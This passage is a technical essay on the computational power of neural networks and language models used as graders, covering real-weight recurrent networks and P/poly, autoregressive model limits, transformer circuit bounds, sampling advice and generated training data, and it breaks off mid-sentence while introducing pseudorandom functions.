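Their networks are recurrent, which means that neurons feed one another in loops and the network can run for many steps on one input. Neuron $i$ holds a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and updates it at each step by the rule

$$x_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \sum_j b_{ij}\,u_j(t) + c_i\Big).$$

The $u_j$ are input lines that deliver one bit at a time, and the $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights. The function $\sigma$ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The weights and the number of neurons stay the same for inputs of any length.

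The languages such a network can decide depend on whether its weights are integers, rational numbers, or arbitrary real numbers. With integer weights, every neuron holds 0 or 1 and the network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. With rational weights, networks have the same power as Turing machines and decide exactly P in polynomial time. With real weights, they decide exactly P/poly in polynomial time and every language in exponential time.

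The jump from P to P/poly comes from a way of using one number as a stack of bits. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* uses base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1:

$$q = \sum_i \frac{2w_i + 1}{4^{\,i+1}}.$$

The string 1110 becomes $\tfrac34 + \tfrac3{16} + \tfrac3{64} + \tfrac1{256} = \tfrac{253}{256}$. A neuron reads the top bit by computing $\sigma(4q-2)$, which is 1 here because $4q-2$ is about 1.95. Another neuron removes that bit by computing $4q-3 = \tfrac{61}{64}$, the code for the remaining string 110. (If the top bit is 0, the neuron subtracts 1 instead of 3.) The base-4 digits 0 and 2 never occur, so a code is at most $\tfrac12$ if its first bit is 0 and at least $\tfrac34$ if its first bit is 1, and no neuron has to distinguish nearly equal numbers.

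A weight with infinitely many digits is therefore a stack of unlimited depth that someone filled before the network started. Siegelmann and Sontag fill it with circuits. In their base-9 code, the digit 6 opens a level of the circuit and 0 opens a gate. The next two digits give the gate's type: 42 for AND, 44 for OR, 22 for NOT. After them, each node on the level below gets one digit, 4 if it feeds the gate and 2 if it doesn't. A NOT gate that takes the second of three inputs is written 022242. An 8 marks the start of the circuit for each new input length. The whole sequence, written after the point, is one number between 0 and 1.

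*Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) gives the retrieval as a short program. The network counts the $n$ input bits as they arrive, copies the weight into a neuron, and pops digits until it has passed $n$ markers. It pushes the digits that follow onto a second stack until it meets the next marker. Pushing reverses their order, so the weight stores each circuit back to front. The second stack now holds $C_n$, and the rest of the network is a general-purpose evaluator that runs $C_n$ on the input. The whole network has roughly 1,000 neurons. The networks that decide UHALT and any other language in P/poly can be identical except for one weight.

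Infinitely many digits do not give unlimited power in polynomial time, because a short run can use only the early ones. Siegelmann's argument tracks rounding errors. Suppose the network has $N$ neurons and $M$ input lines, and let $L = N + M + 1$. Let $W$ be one more than the size of the largest weight. Cutting the digits off introduces an error of at most $\delta_w$ in each weight and $\delta_p$ in each neuron, and one step multiplies existing errors by at most $LW$. After $t$ steps the error is at most

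$$(LW)^t\,(L\delta_w + \delta_p),$$

and the output stays correct if this is below $\tfrac14$. About $t \log_2(LW)$ digits of precision are enough. With 1,000 neurons and weights no larger than 10, that is about 13 binary digits for each step of the run. A run of polynomial length thus depends on polynomially many digits, and a Turing machine that receives those digits as advice can simulate the network.

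### How much information a weight contains

Some irrational weights add no power. A short program can quickly print as many digits of $\pi$ as needed, so a network with $\pi - 3$ as a weight still decides only languages in P. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, made this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For an infinite sequence of digits, they consider how many bits a fixed universal program needs to print the first $n$ digits within a time limit. A sequence belongs to $K[f, g]$ if there is a second sequence such that the program can print the first $n$ digits of the original from the first $f(n)$ bits of the second in $g(n)$ steps. The program is also given $n$, which does not count toward the $f(n)$ bits.

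The time limit matters a great deal. Consider the sequence whose $i$-th bit records whether the $i$-th computer program halts. No program prints this sequence, but about $\log n$ bits of advice are enough to compute its first $n$ entries, because they can encode how many of the first $n$ programs halt. One can run all $n$ programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The sequence therefore contains little information if time is unlimited, but the running time of this method grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

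Balcázar and colleagues prove that polynomial-time networks whose weights have first $n$ digits computable from $f(n)$ bits in polynomial time decide exactly the languages that polynomial-time machines decide with $f(n)$ bits of advice. The advice for each input length must be an initial segment of the advice for longer inputs, as one would expect, since a network reads the digits of its weights from left to right.

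| Weights | Languages the network decides in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Integers | Those of finite automata |
| Reals whose digits a fixed program prints in polynomial time (all rationals included) | P |
| Reals whose first $n$ digits come from about $\log n$ bits, in polynomial time | P/log, with one string for all lengths up to $n$ |
| Reals whose digits some program prints, however slowly | The decidable languages in P/poly |
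| All reals | P/poly |

An infinite hierarchy of complexity classes lies between P and P/poly. If one bound on the information in the weights grows sufficiently faster than another, networks under the larger bound decide strictly more languages. The proof takes an incompressible sequence of digits, inserts zeros to give it the desired amount of information per digit, and shows that a network under the smaller bound could decide the resulting language only if the original sequence were compressible.

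The 2023 refinement tightens the link to individual weights and running times. If a network with one real weight $r$ runs for $f(n)$ steps, a Turing machine can simulate it in about $f(n)^3$ steps, using the first $c \cdot f(n)$ digits of $r$ as advice for some constant $c$. A network can simulate such a machine with only a constant-factor increase in time. The same paper extends the hierarchy to networks whose weights change during the run. In these networks, a single weight that switches between 0 and 1 is enough to reach P/poly if the schedule of switches is arbitrary. The schedule supplies the advice over time, so the weight doesn't need infinite precision, but someone must still know the schedule.

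It also covers networks with rational weights and random coins whose bias is an arbitrary real number. These networks get only logarithmic advice, because learning the $k$-th binary digit of a coin's bias takes on the order of $4^k$ flips, so a polynomial number of flips reveals only about $\log n$ digits.

### Noise, finite precision and where the digits come from

Siegelmann and Sontag describe their networks as weakly robust, since sufficiently small errors do not change the result over a given number of steps. By the error bound above, however, the tolerance shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, so noise of any fixed size eventually exceeds it. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied networks with such analog noise, and according to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, it reduces the networks' computational power to that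 of finite automata or less. Intuitively, noise blurs nearby values together, so a fixed number of neurons has only finitely many reliably distinguishable states.

Ordinary digital hardware has the same problem even without noise. Siegelmann and Sontag's example circuit has three inputs and four gates, and its code is 26 digits long in base 9. That is about 82 bits, more than a standard 64-bit number can hold.

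A few large weights can hold many bits at finite precision, if the weights may be arbitrarily long. He and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, use this to show that the number of neurons is a bad measure of a network's size. Their network computes an arbitrary yes-or-no function of $n$ bits by splitting the input in half. The first half selects one of $2^{n/2}$ weights, each of which stores $2^{n/2}$ answers in its binary digits, and the second half selects one of those digits. For 20-bit inputs this takes on the order of a thousand neurons, with 1,024 weights of 1,024 bits each, whereas Shannon's bound for circuits is around 50,000 gates. But the weights still contain $2^{20}$ bits in total, and when He and Papakonstantinou count the bits of the weights as part of the network's size, they again get a bound close to Shannon's. A thousand long weights can therefore hold the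 same amount of advice as a million short ones, and the counting bounds for weight files apply to both.

The logician Martin Davis raised a different objection to real-weight networks, arguing that their output can be uncomputable only because someone put uncomputable numbers into the weights. The table above supports him, because if a program can print the digits of the weights, a program can also do everything the network does. Siegelmann and Sontag defend their networks as models of physical systems, in which a resistance or a spring's stiffness may have a value that nobody can measure exactly or compute. They concede that rational constants would give the same behaviour over any finite stretch of time. The weights of a trained network are computable in any case, because a program produced them.

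Davis's objection does not address speed. Some languages that contain only strings of ones are decidable, but every program that decides them needs far more than polynomial time, say $2^{2^n}$ steps. A computable weight can store their answers, one bit for each length, and a network can then read off the $n$-th answer in about $n$ steps. Balcázar and colleagues' proof describes how to produce weights for any decidable language in P/poly. The procedure goes through the candidate advice strings in order, tests each on every input up to length $n$ with a slow but correct decision program, and keeps the first that makes no mistake. The network outputs only what a person or a program worked out earlier, but it can do so far faster than anyone could work it out again, which is the property that matters for a grader.

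### The parameters of a language model as advice

Recurrent networks with a thousand neurons are a long way from the systems that people now use as graders. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, bring advice directly into the theory of language models. A language model assigns a probability to every string of symbols. An autoregressive model, which is the usual kind, does it one symbol at a time:

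$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of the next symbol given everything before it, and the model computes each one quickly.

Lin and colleagues treat the architecture as a Turing machine $M$ and the parameters as a string $\theta_n$, which can differ for each input length $n$. $M$ reads $\theta_n$ and produces a specialised machine that handles strings of length $n$. The parameters are *compact* if their length grows only polynomially in $n$, and building and running the specialised machine must also take polynomial time. $\theta_n$ may come from any source, including unlimited training or an oracle that answers uncomputable questions. This is the definition of P/poly, except that the machine produces scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

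Without the limit on size, the parameters can hold a complete lookup table. Lin and colleagues arrange it as a trie, a tree that branches on each successive symbol and stores the answer at the end of each path. This *lookup model* finds the answer in time proportional to the input's length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, however, there are $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ strings of three tokens, 27 times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model. Lin and colleagues see a practical relative of the lookup model in systems that search an indexed copy of their training data as they run. The storage these systems use grows in proportion to the data instead of being limited to a fixed number of weights.

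Their main theorem concerns the *support* of a model, the set of strings to which it gives a probability above zero. If NP is not contained in P/poly, there is a language in P that is not the support of any autoregressive model with compact parameters. The language consists of strings $\varphi a$, where $\varphi$ is a logical formula and $a$ is an assignment that satisfies it, so membership is easy to decide by evaluating the formula.

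To see why autoregressive models fail on it, suppose that one had exactly this support. After the model has read a formula, it must give the next symbol "1" a positive probability exactly when some satisfying assignment begins with 1. Now take any formula $\varphi$ and add a new first variable $A$ to form

$$\varphi' = \lnot A \lor \varphi.$$

The formula $\varphi'$ is always satisfiable, because $A$ can be false. It has a satisfying assignment with $A$ true only if $\varphi$ is satisfiable. So we can test whether $\varphi$ is satisfiable by feeding $\varphi'$ to the model and checking whether the probability of "1" is above zero. With compact parameters, this would put satisfiability in P/poly, which Karp and Lipton's theorem makes very unlikely.

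The difficulty comes from the order of the work. Checking a finished assignment is easy, but an autoregressive model has to divide up its probability before the assignment has appeared, and to do that exactly it would have to solve the formula. This matters for how one builds a grader. Suppose a grader reads the question and the proposed answer and only then returns a verdict. It faces the easy problem. If it instead uses the probability that a language model gives to the answer, it faces the hard one. Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that nobody can rely on such a probability to verify a witness. (They also discuss energy-based models, which give a whole string a single score without having to make the scores add up to one. Those can have any language in P as their support, at the price that drawing samples from them may be very slow.)

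The theorem may not constrain real models, since they give every string some probability. Lin and colleagues have two further results that cover such models. For a suitable target distribution, every compact autoregressive model whose support includes the target's support ranks some impossible string at least as high as a possible one, even among strings of similar length. For a suitable target, no compact autoregressive model can estimate all the next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor, even with random bits and even if no probability in the target is zero.

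Like the theorems about SAT, these results are worst-case and asymptotic. For any polynomial $f$, any training scheme that returns a model of size $f(n)$ for strings of up to $n$ symbols must fail once $n$ is large enough, even with unlimited data and computing power. The theorem doesn't give the length at which that happens or how many strings the model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether *most* languages in P cause this failure, or only some.

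### What written-out reasoning changes

Many current models write intermediate steps before an answer. Lin and colleagues treat these steps as latent symbols, which the model generates but which are not part of the final string. The probability of a string $x$ is then a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. There may be exponentially many of these, so the probability can be very hard to compute even though sampling from the model is easy.

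With hidden symbols, the possible supports are exactly the languages in NP/poly, the counterpart of P/poly in which the machine may also guess a witness. These include every language in P, and in particular the language of formulas with their solutions. The hidden symbols have to come before the visible ones. For satisfiability, the model can first write an assignment privately and then write a formula which that assignment satisfies, so every satisfiable formula has some chance of appearing and no unsatisfiable one does. This does not show that reasoning steps let a model solve NP-hard problems, because the model chooses a formula to fit an answer it already has, whereas a grader has to answer a question that someone else chose.

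Writing out steps gives the model more time on each question. If the number of steps is polynomial and each takes polynomial time, the total is polynomial, and the model with its weights still decides only languages in P/poly. Lin and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply to a model that spends more than polynomial time predicting the next symbol. A model that reasons for exponentially many steps could try every assignment without any advice.

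### One pass through a transformer

Written-out steps give a network more time to compute, which matters because a single pass through it is shallow. Most current language models are transformers. For every position in the text, each layer of a transformer takes weighted averages of information from the other positions, a mechanism called attention, and then applies a fixed function to the result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, study transformers with a fixed number of layers in which every intermediate value has on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. A value of that size can store a position in the text but not the whole text.

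They compare such transformers with threshold circuits, whose gates count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the languages that such circuits decide with polynomial size and constant depth, meaning that the longest path from input to output doesn't grow with $n$. Their two upper bounds differ only in how the circuits are obtained, so they clearly illustrate what advice does.

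The proof of the nonuniform bound uses lookup tables. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can store its whole truth table. Each step inside a transformer, apart from the long sums in the attention averages, is a function of that many bits. Replacing each of these steps with its table and computing the sums with threshold gates gives a threshold circuit of constant depth. The argument doesn't require the tabulated functions to be computable, so the tables could contain any advice.

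For the uniform bound, Merrill and Sabharwal add the assumption that a program can compute each inner function using memory proportional to $\log n$. The program can then print the tables instead of receiving them, and a single Turing machine with very little memory generates the circuits for all lengths. This puts the transformer in *uniform* $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so it cannot decide any undecidable language. If uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, then for large enough inputs no such transformer can exactly solve systems of linear equations in one pass. The theorem does not cover models that read back their own output.

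We can learn little from the proof's tables about networks of practical size. Suppose one position in a transformer carries a thousand 16-bit numbers, and the input has 2,048 tokens. Then $\log_2 n$ is 11, the constant $c$ is about 1,450, and the table for a single function would have $2^{16{,}000}$ entries. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results don't rule out practical transformers solving hard problems on short inputs.

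A transformer can also receive advice through its input instead of its weights. With $2d$ layers, it can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth $d$ written into its input, using two layers for each level of the circuit. In the first, each wire's token fetches the value of the gate it points to. In the second, each gate averages over its wires and compares the result with its threshold. If every input of length $n$ comes with a description of the circuit for that length, such transformers can decide every language in nonuniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$, including some that no Turing machine can decide without advice. The description is an advice string because it depends only on the input's length. A reference sheet that a developer puts before every question plays a similar role, and a person can read and correct it, unlike weights.

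### One set of weights for every length

Lin and colleagues allow a separate parameter vector for each length, but they note that in practice one vector serves all lengths. Strictly speaking, the comparison with advice then fails, because a network with fixed finite weights that runs for polynomially many steps is a program with a long hard-coded constant. It therefore decides a language in P and cannot decide UHALT. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can decide UHALT with one set of weights for all lengths only because those weights contain infinitely many digits.

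Lin and colleagues construct distributions in which the score of a whole string is easy to compute but the next-symbol probabilities are uncomputable. No autoregressive model with a single fixed parameter vector can fit these distributions, but a model with a suitable compact vector for each string length can fit some of them. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

The usual reply is that real models have a maximum input size, and that developers keep replacing them with larger ones. On this view, the sequence $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$ corresponds to the succession of models, and each model is one term. Lin and colleagues' theorem fits this view well because it concerns any scheme that would supply ever larger models for ever longer inputs.

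But whether the succession is nonuniform in any useful sense depends on who produces it. He and Papakonstantinou prove that if a polynomial-time program can print the network for each length $n$, then the networks together decide exactly P. So if training takes only polynomial time, the succession goes beyond P only when the training data contain something that no fast program could have produced, and nobody has shown that human proofs or physical measurements do. (Even inside P, work done in advance can make the difference between a second and a century.)

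It may be better to ask about one weight file rather than sequences. Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit applies to finite strings, and its value depends on the limit. Given months of computing time, the training data and a record of the random choices, a fairly short program can reproduce the file bit for bit. In the few seconds the model takes to answer a question, presumably no program much shorter than the file (or a compressed copy of it) can do so. This is only a presumption because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and proving that a particular string has no short, fast description is usually out of reach. Still, this seems the most defensible sense in which a single finite model has advice, because its weights contain the results of work that nobody could repeat in the time the model takes to answer.

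### Computation per token as a limit

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argued that the amount of computation a language model does per token limits the tasks it can carry out or verify. This reasoning is sound for a single model and inputs of unlimited length. According to Lin and colleagues, a transformer scores a string of $n$ tokens in time proportional to $n^2$. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$, even by a program with hard-coded constants. A model that answers such a problem in about $n^2$ steps must therefore be wrong on some inputs.

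The theorem compares programs over all input lengths, however, and a model accepts inputs only up to some maximum. Within that maximum, precomputed weights can let a model answer in fewer steps than it would take to compute the answer from scratch. The trie of a lookup model returns a stored verdict in time proportional to the length of the question, even if the verdict took a year to work out. For short enough questions, a weight file has room for every verdict, no matter how hard the questions are. So a limit on computation per token limits what a grader can get right only when combined with a limit on storage.

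Any such limit should be applied to the total computation for the whole answer, because a model that writes out its reasoning repeats its per-token computation many times. It should also account for certificates, since a grader that receives one, such as a satisfying assignment, can verify a result with far less work than it took to find. Without a certificate, checking that a schedule is the shortest possible can be about as hard as finding it.

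Replacing running time with circuit size repairs the argument. A network that uses all its weights for every token performs at least one operation per weight per token, so computation grows with storage. The whole run can be written as one circuit with the weights built in. If every circuit that decides the task at input length $n$ is larger than this one, the model must make mistakes at that length. This version accounts for precomputed weights because they are part of the circuit. If the model can also search an external store, the store must be counted too. The repaired bound can rarely be applied to tasks people care about, because the proven circuit lower bounds for specific problems in NP are only a small constant times $n$, and every network in use is far larger than that.

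## Theorems on whether training can find good advice

*Computational foundations of the human world* notes that the advice model does not count the resources needed to find the right procedure for each input length. A developer who trains a grader needs data and computing time to look for good weights, and may not find them even where they exist. Which problems in P/poly a grader can be trained to solve depends mostly on where the examples and their labels come from.

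### Advice in the form of a training set

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, defined a complexity class for this setting, BPP/samp. A language $L$ is in BPP/samp if there are two randomised polynomial-time programs, a sampler $D$ and a learner $M$. Given a length $n$, the sampler draws inputs of that length at random. Each input $x_i$ arrives with a label $y_i$, which is 1 if $x_i$ is in $L$ and 0 otherwise. With $T$ standing for a training set of polynomially many such pairs, the learner must satisfy, for every input $x$ of length $n$,

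$$\Pr\big[M(x, T) = L(x)\big] \ge \tfrac{2}{3},$$

where $L(x)$ is the correct label of $x$ and the probability covers both the draw of $T$ and the learner's own random bits. $M$ does the training as well as the answering, so both must finish in polynomial time.

A training set of this kind is *sampling advice*. It depends on the input length and on chance, but not on the question. The definition limits the sampler's running time but not how the labels are obtained. The labels are assumed to be correct, like the bits of an advice string.

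One labelled example per length can be enough to decide an undecidable language. Huang and colleagues give a general construction. Applied to UHALT, it gives a language $L$ that contains, at length $n$, the strings with an odd number of ones if the program encoded by $n$ halts, and the strings with an even number of ones if it runs forever. No program decides $L$, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. But a learner that receives one labelled string can compare the label with the number of ones in the string to find out which rule holds at that length, a bit that no program can compute for every $n$. It can then decide every other string of that length by counting ones.

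The argument of Adleman's theorem shows that BPP/samp lies inside P/poly. It runs the algorithm $18n$ times, each with a fresh training set, and takes the majority answer. Some single collection of $18n$ training sets and random strings gives the right majority answer on every input of length $n$, and that collection is the advice string. Huang and colleagues left open whether P/poly is strictly larger.

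### Hiding the advice in the choice of examples

Whether training can find good advice depends on how the inputs are chosen. Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, allows the inputs to come from any distribution, not just one that a fast program can sample. The resulting class, BPP/samp(All), equals P/poly.

To prove this, he hides the advice in how often each input turns up. Let the advice string $a$ have $q$ bits, and number the inputs $0, 1, 2, \dots$ Input $i$ stands for the $i$-th bit of the advice, counting from zero. It appears with probability $p_0$ if that bit is 0 and $2p_0$ if it is 1, and inputs numbered $q$ or higher never appear. The probabilities must add up to 1, so

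$$p_0 = \frac{1}{q + w},$$

where $w$ is the number of ones in $a$. For the advice 1011, $p_0 = 1/7$ and the first four inputs have probabilities $2/7$, $1/7$, $2/7$ and $2/7$. The learner counts how often each input occurs in its training set, reads a count near the largest as 1 and a count near the smallest as 0, and then runs the advice-taking machine on the recovered string. It never looks at the labels.

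Decoding succeeds if every observed frequency is within $p_0/10$ of the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance of this is at least $2/3$ with

$$N = 200\,q^2 \ln(6q) \le 1200\,q^3$$

examples. Sending 1,000 bits this way takes about 1.7 billion examples by the first expression, although a sharper tail bound brings that down to roughly ten million. The construction also needs a small repair. An advice string of all zeros and one of all ones produce the same even distribution, so the encoder should append a fixed 0 and a fixed 1 for the learner to compare against.

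Whoever sets the frequencies must already have the advice, but the construction shows that information can enter weights through the selection of examples as well as through their labels. A corpus of questions that mathematicians thought worth asking has also been selected, though nobody chose the questions in order to encode information.

The trick fails if the distribution is fixed in advance. Pérez-Guijarro proves that for any fixed sequence of distributions, one for each length, sampling advice is strictly weaker than P/poly. His proof uses languages that contain exactly one string of each length $n$, which $n$ bits of advice can specify. For most choices of that string, a polynomial-size sample from the fixed distribution almost certainly misses it, so every label is 0. The training set therefore looks the same whether the string is $u$ or $v$, but the learner must accept $u$ in the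 first case and reject it in the second. Pérez-Guijarro then builds a single language on which every pair of learner and training-set size fails, each at its own input length.

BPP/samp itself lets the sampler vary but requires it to be a polynomial-time program. There are only countably many such programs, so the same construction works against all of them, and BPP/samp is strictly smaller than P/poly. This answers the question that Huang and colleagues left open.

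These separations concern worst-case correctness. On Pérez-Guijarro's languages, a grader that always rejects is wrong on only one string of each length, so it would pass nearly any test. He also studies average-case learning, where the learner only has to be right on most inputs from a stated distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) uses separate distributions for the training examples and the test questions, since the most instructive examples need not be the most typical.

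### When the whole pipeline is a program

Many developers now train on data that programs generate. Suppose one polynomial-time program writes the questions and the labels for length $n$, a second fits the weights to them, and the network then answers in polynomial time. Put together, the three steps are

$$x \;\longmapsto\; \text{Answer}\big(x,\ \text{Train}(\text{Generate}(n))\big), \qquad n = |x|.$$

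This is a single randomised program that handles every length, and it runs in polynomial time because each step in the chain does. If it returns the right verdict on each input with probability at least $2/3$, the language it decides is in BPP by definition. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, the training method or the quality of the labels. The theorem of He and Papakonstantinou gives the same result for networks that a fast program can print, and the pipeline argument adds the data and the random choices made during training.

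The weights of such a network still save time, though they do not enlarge the class of solvable problems. If training takes $C$ steps and each answer takes $t$, then answering $Q$ questions takes an average of $C/Q + t$ steps per question, which is close to $t$ for large $Q$.

Pérez-Guijarro, Pagès-Zamora and Fonollosa (2023), in *Relation between quantum advantage in supervised learning and quantum computational advantage*, prove a result of this kind about quantum computers. Some functions are easy for a quantum computer to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard for a classical one. Training data can close that gap. But if a classical program can generate the training set efficiently, the learner could have made the data itself, so a quantum advantage in learning exists exactly when there is one in computing.

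The pipeline argument depends heavily on its polynomial bound. In *On Bounded Advice Classes*, Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko (2024) study when advice produced by a more powerful but still limited machine lets a polynomial-time program decide languages it could not decide alone. The training of machine-learning models is one of their motivating cases. In the table, EXP is the class of problems solvable in $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial $p$, EXPSPACE is the class solvable with that much memory, and an oracle is a subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step.

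| What produces the advice | Does it add languages to P? |
|---|---|
| A polynomial-time program | No |
| A polynomial-time program with an oracle for NP | Yes, if and only if EXP with an NP oracle is larger than EXP |
| A program with polynomial memory | Yes, if and only if EXPSPACE is larger than EXP |
| An exponential-time program | Yes |
| Anything at all | Yes, including undecidable languages |

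The proof for exponential time needs far less than exponential time. By the time hierarchy theorem, some language can be decided in $2^{m^3}$ steps on inputs of $m$ bits but not in $2^{m^2}$. We can read each input as a number $n$, which has about $\log n$ bits, and rewrite it as a string of $n$ ones. Deciding the new language then takes more than $2^{(\log n)^2} = n^{\log n}$ steps, which grows faster than every polynomial, while $2^{(\log n)^3}$ steps are enough. One bit of advice for each length replaces this computation. Preparation that takes only slightly more than polynomial time can therefore produce useful advice.

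### Labels that no fast program could supply

If generated data cannot take a network beyond BPP, anything beyond it has to come from elsewhere, and physical measurement is the case that theorists understand best. In the motivating example of Huang and colleagues, the input is a list of $p$ numbers that sets the starting state of a quantum system. The system evolves, someone measures it, and the function $f(x)$ is the average result. If a classical program could compute $f$ quickly for every such system, classical computers would be as powerful as quantum ones, which most researchers doubt. Yet $f$ has a simple form:

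$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{p}\sum_{l=1}^{p} B_{kl}\, x_k^{*}\, x_l.$$

The star marks complex conjugation, which leaves real numbers unchanged. For a fixed system, the $p^2$ coefficients $B_{kl}$ are constants. It is believed that no fast classical program can calculate them from a description of the system, but a classical learner can estimate them from measured examples. Its average error after $N$ examples is at most $c\sqrt{p^2/N}$ for some constant $c$, so with $p = 100$ and a million examples the error is at most $0.1c$. The fitted coefficients then act as advice, because they depend only on the system and can be reused for every later question.

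Huang and colleagues concede that the example needs about as many data points as coefficients to fit, and the rest of their work covers harder cases. Google Research's *Quantum Machine Learning and the Power of Data* mentions fusion and chemical reactions as natural processes that could supply such labels.

Every language in BPP/samp is in P/poly, so a classical learner of this kind cannot solve a quantum problem outside P/poly, whatever measurements make up its training set. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) builds on the assumption that such problems exist.

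Labels from people play the same role in the definition, but what they add is less clear. Huang and colleagues remark that if the universe computed classically, a randomised classical program could compute all obtainable data, and the data would add nothing to BPP. On that view, a mathematician's verdict is also the output of a process that a program could imitate, and it is valuable because the process took so long. This hardly matters to someone building a grader, because a verdict may rest on years of one person's work and centuries of literature, and nobody can rerun that for each new question.

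### Generated data for NP-hard problems

A developer who wants a grader for an NP-hard problem needs many correctly labelled instances, and labelling them with an exact solver can take exponential time. Developers usually avoid this by constructing instances so that the answers are known in advance. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that generating instances this way changes the problem.

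Suppose a fast randomised program outputs instances together with their correct labels. Anyone who knows the random bits the program used can confirm an instance's label, whether "yes" or "no", by rerunning the program and checking that the same instance and label come out. The random bits are therefore a short witness for either label, which puts the task of labelling the program's own outputs in $\mathsf{NP} \cap \mathsf{coNP}$. Unless NP = coNP, that class contains no NP-hard problem, so the generated task is easier than the original NP-hard task, and the program must miss some instances altogether. The result also holds if the program starts from a few instances labelled by a slow solver and generates more by applying label-preserving changes.

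The theorem does not establish how much the program misses. Yehuda and colleagues construct an extreme case, an NP-hard language in which the first bit of almost any efficiently generated instance gives away its label. The first bit is wrong only when the rest of the string belongs to a set that efficient programs almost never generate strings from. They add that a model relying on this shortcut would have very low accuracy on the full problem. That can't be true for inputs chosen uniformly, because flipping coins is an efficient way to generate strings, so the set must contain only a small fraction of them. A grader using the first bit would be right on nearly all questions of a given length and wrong on a few that are very hard to find.

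Their experiment used conjunctive query containment, the problem of deciding whether the results of one database query always lie within the results of another. It is NP-complete. They labelled a seed set of query pairs with a theorem prover, made 99 more pairs from each by rewrites that preserve the label, and trained five recurrent networks on 15 million pairs. On 500,000 unseen pairs made in the same way, average accuracy was 94.2%. They then tried two test sets that the solver had labelled directly. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries have two clauses, and the other held 250,000 larger pairs, balanced between the two labels. Accuracy fell on both, and it fell further on the larger pairs. (Answering "not contained" every time would have scored over 90% on the first set.)

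The drop shows that the networks had learned something specific to the generated data. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the new test sets also had a different mix of query sizes, and networks often do badly after such a change for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The networks were also small even for 2020, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The theorem doesn't depend on the network, but Yehuda and colleagues note that it leaves open what a network could learn from labels produced by a slow solver, and that it doesn't cover methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning.

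### Divisor claims made backwards

A problem in $\mathsf{NP} \cap \mathsf{coNP}$ can still be very hard. The divisor problem is in that class, because a divisor proves that a claim is true and a complete prime factorisation proves that a claim is false. Anyone can check that the listed numbers are prime, that they multiply to $N$, and that they all exceed the bound $K$. The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out good generated data for this problem, and such data is easy to make without factoring, by choosing two primes and multiplying them. For example, $101 \times 113 = 11{,}413$, so the claim that 11,413 has a divisor between 2 and 105 is true, and the claim that it has one between 2 and 100 is false.

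The same method also works for 300-digit numbers, the size in the grader's question. About one in 115 odd numbers of 100 digits is prime, and about one in 230 of 200 digits, so a program that tests random candidates can quickly find a prime of each length and multiply the two. It can produce millions of labelled claims, all with correct labels.

By the pipeline argument, training on these examples cannot teach a network to judge such claims unless factoring is easy. Suppose polynomial-time training on them produced a grader that was right about every bound. Anyone could then factor $N$ by binary search, asking the grader at each step whether a divisor lies below the midpoint of the remaining range. About 500 questions would find the smallest prime factor of a 300-digit number. Generating the data, training the grader and asking the questions would together make a fast factoring algorithm.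 Pérez-Guijarro and colleagues apply this argument to a related task, learning the sum of a number's distinct prime factors. Their generator picks how many distinct primes the number will have, then the primes, then the power of each, so that the results are spread almost evenly over all numbers of the given size with few distinct primes. If numbers with two distinct prime factors are hard to factor, no efficient classical learner can learn the sum from these data.

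Labels that take more computation to produce would not help either. Suppose a quantum computer factored random numbers and supplied the answers. The learner can already generate pairs with almost the same distribution by multiplication, so it would gain almost nothing. Such labels add something only when nobody can choose the answer first and build the question from it, as with the factors of a particular number that somebody else chose. The weights can store a label for that number, but only as an entry in a lookup table.

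### Small circuits that no efficient learner finds

It is not known whether small circuits for factoring exist, so learning might fail there because there is nothing to find. Cryptography provides functions that certainly have small circuits, which no efficient learner can find under standard assumptions.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in the 1980s. A pseudorandom function family contains one function $f_k$ for each secret key $k$. Anyone who has the key can compute $f_k$ quickly. Anyone who lacks it cannot tell $f_k$ in polynomial time from a function whose values were decided by coin flips, even if they can ask for the value of $f_k$ at inputs of their choice.

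Their construction starts from a generator that stretches a short random string $s$ into two strings of the same length, $G_0(s)$ and $G_1(s)$, which together look random. To evaluate $f_k$ on the input $x_1 x_2 \dots x_n$, begin with the key and apply $G_0$ or $G_1$ once for each input bit:

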